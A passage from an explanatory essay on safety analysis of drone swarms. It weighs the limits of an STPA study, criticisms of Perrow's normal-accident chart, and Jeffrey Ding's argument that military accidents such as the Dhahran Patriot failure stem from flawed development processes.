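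The study's results come from only two sessions on one day in February 2024, and gusts interrupted one of them. Most of the hazards arose between people and drones, so the study provides little evidence about drones that steer by one another. For a larger swarm, the map in the second step would have to treat every drone as a controller of the drones that respond to it. For an auction, analysts would have to ask what happens if a bid arrives late or reaches only half the swarm. Stensrud and colleagues say that their method is more complete than informal analysis, but they do not report a comparison on the same flights. STPA can show that an entry in the table is wrong, but it doesn't estimate how likely a hazard is or how often the swarm will have an accident.

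### Objections to the chart

The scores are subjective, and experts have placed the same system in different quadrants. Shoults describes the world stock market as complex and loosely coupled, because the effects of an event may take months to appear. Scharre uses the same market to warn about automated systems that interact too fast for people to intervene. Both can be correct, since Shoults is describing prices over months and Scharre is describing trading within minutes, but an analyst who does not specify the period could defend either placement. High reliability theorists also disagree with Dulac and colleagues about where aircraft carriers and air traffic control belong.

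A scorer's interests can also affect the scores. After the Challenger accident, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with the higher estimates coming mostly from engineers and the lower ones from managers. The managers of a swarm programme might likewise score every question mark as a no.

Perrow cites a 1999 study by Wolf and Berniker that, in his view, measured complexity and coupling effectively for chemical plants and supported his theory. The study is encouraging, but it covers only one industry, and Perrow is not a neutral judge. For swarms, several analysts could fill in the table separately and compare their answers. They would probably agree more often about whether drones share a receiver than about whether a swarm is "complex".

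A more serious problem is that the theory is hard to refute. It predicts that accidents in some systems are inevitable but rare, so a long safe record doesn't contradict it. A swarm with a 1-in-1,000 chance of a system accident on each mission would still have about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 missions without one. Perrow gives no such rate, so his defenders can always say that the accident has not happened yet. If an accident happens in a supposedly linear system, they can call it a component failure or decide that the system was complex after all.

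Their best reply is that the theory also predicts more system accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems than in others, which researchers can test if they classify the systems beforehand. Perrow has accepted evidence against tight coupling at least once. When the computer failures of 1 January 2000 remained isolated, he concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many people had thought. But he drew that conclusion afterwards, which is the habit critics object to. In a fair test, researchers would record the swarms' scores before trials begin, then compare how many unanticipated combinations of failures occur per 1,000 flights. They would also have to study the uneventful flights. Perrow complains that investigators blame the conditions they find after an accident without checking whether plants with the same conditions have operated safely.

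The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the theory starts too late. *Machine Failing* (Ding 2024) traces several military accidents to decisions that officials and contractors made years earlier, while buying and developing the software. In the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot battery failed to stop a missile that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. Specialists knew the system's timing became less accurate when it ran for long periods, and had already written a correction. They gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

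Ding finds similar warnings before the Patriot shoot-downs of 2003, when operators and pilots already knew that the system had trouble telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones. In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker, and ten sailors died. Its touch-screen steering controls went against the Navy's own design principles, and the Navy had not consulted its experts on how people use machines. In each case, Ding blames a development process in which contractors settled the requirements first and operators tried the product only near the end, when changes were expensive. During the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, by contrast, the developers of the Air Force's flight-planning software worked closely with its users and fixed an outage within 12 hours.

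Perrow's defenders can answer that most of these accidents were not system accidents in his narrow sense, which also excludes Bhopal and Chernobyl. Ding accepts that the second Patriot shoot-down fits Perrow's theory best, because developers could hardly have foreseen the false missile track that led to it. He adds that a poor development process can be why an armed force ends up with a complex and tightly coupled system.

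That reply protects the theory but leaves it fewer accidents to explain. It would also exclude Three Mile Island, Perrow's main example, if an earlier written warning is enough to rule out a system accident. But the warning before Three Mile Island was one among thousands, whereas the specialists in the Dhahran case had identified the exact fault and written the correction.

Ding's cases are a reason to collect known faults before scoring a swarm. Placing the Docklands swarm on Perrow's chart, for example, would not have revealed that its pilots were unaware of their wind display. Operators who fly with a system during its development are more likely to find such problems in time to fix them.
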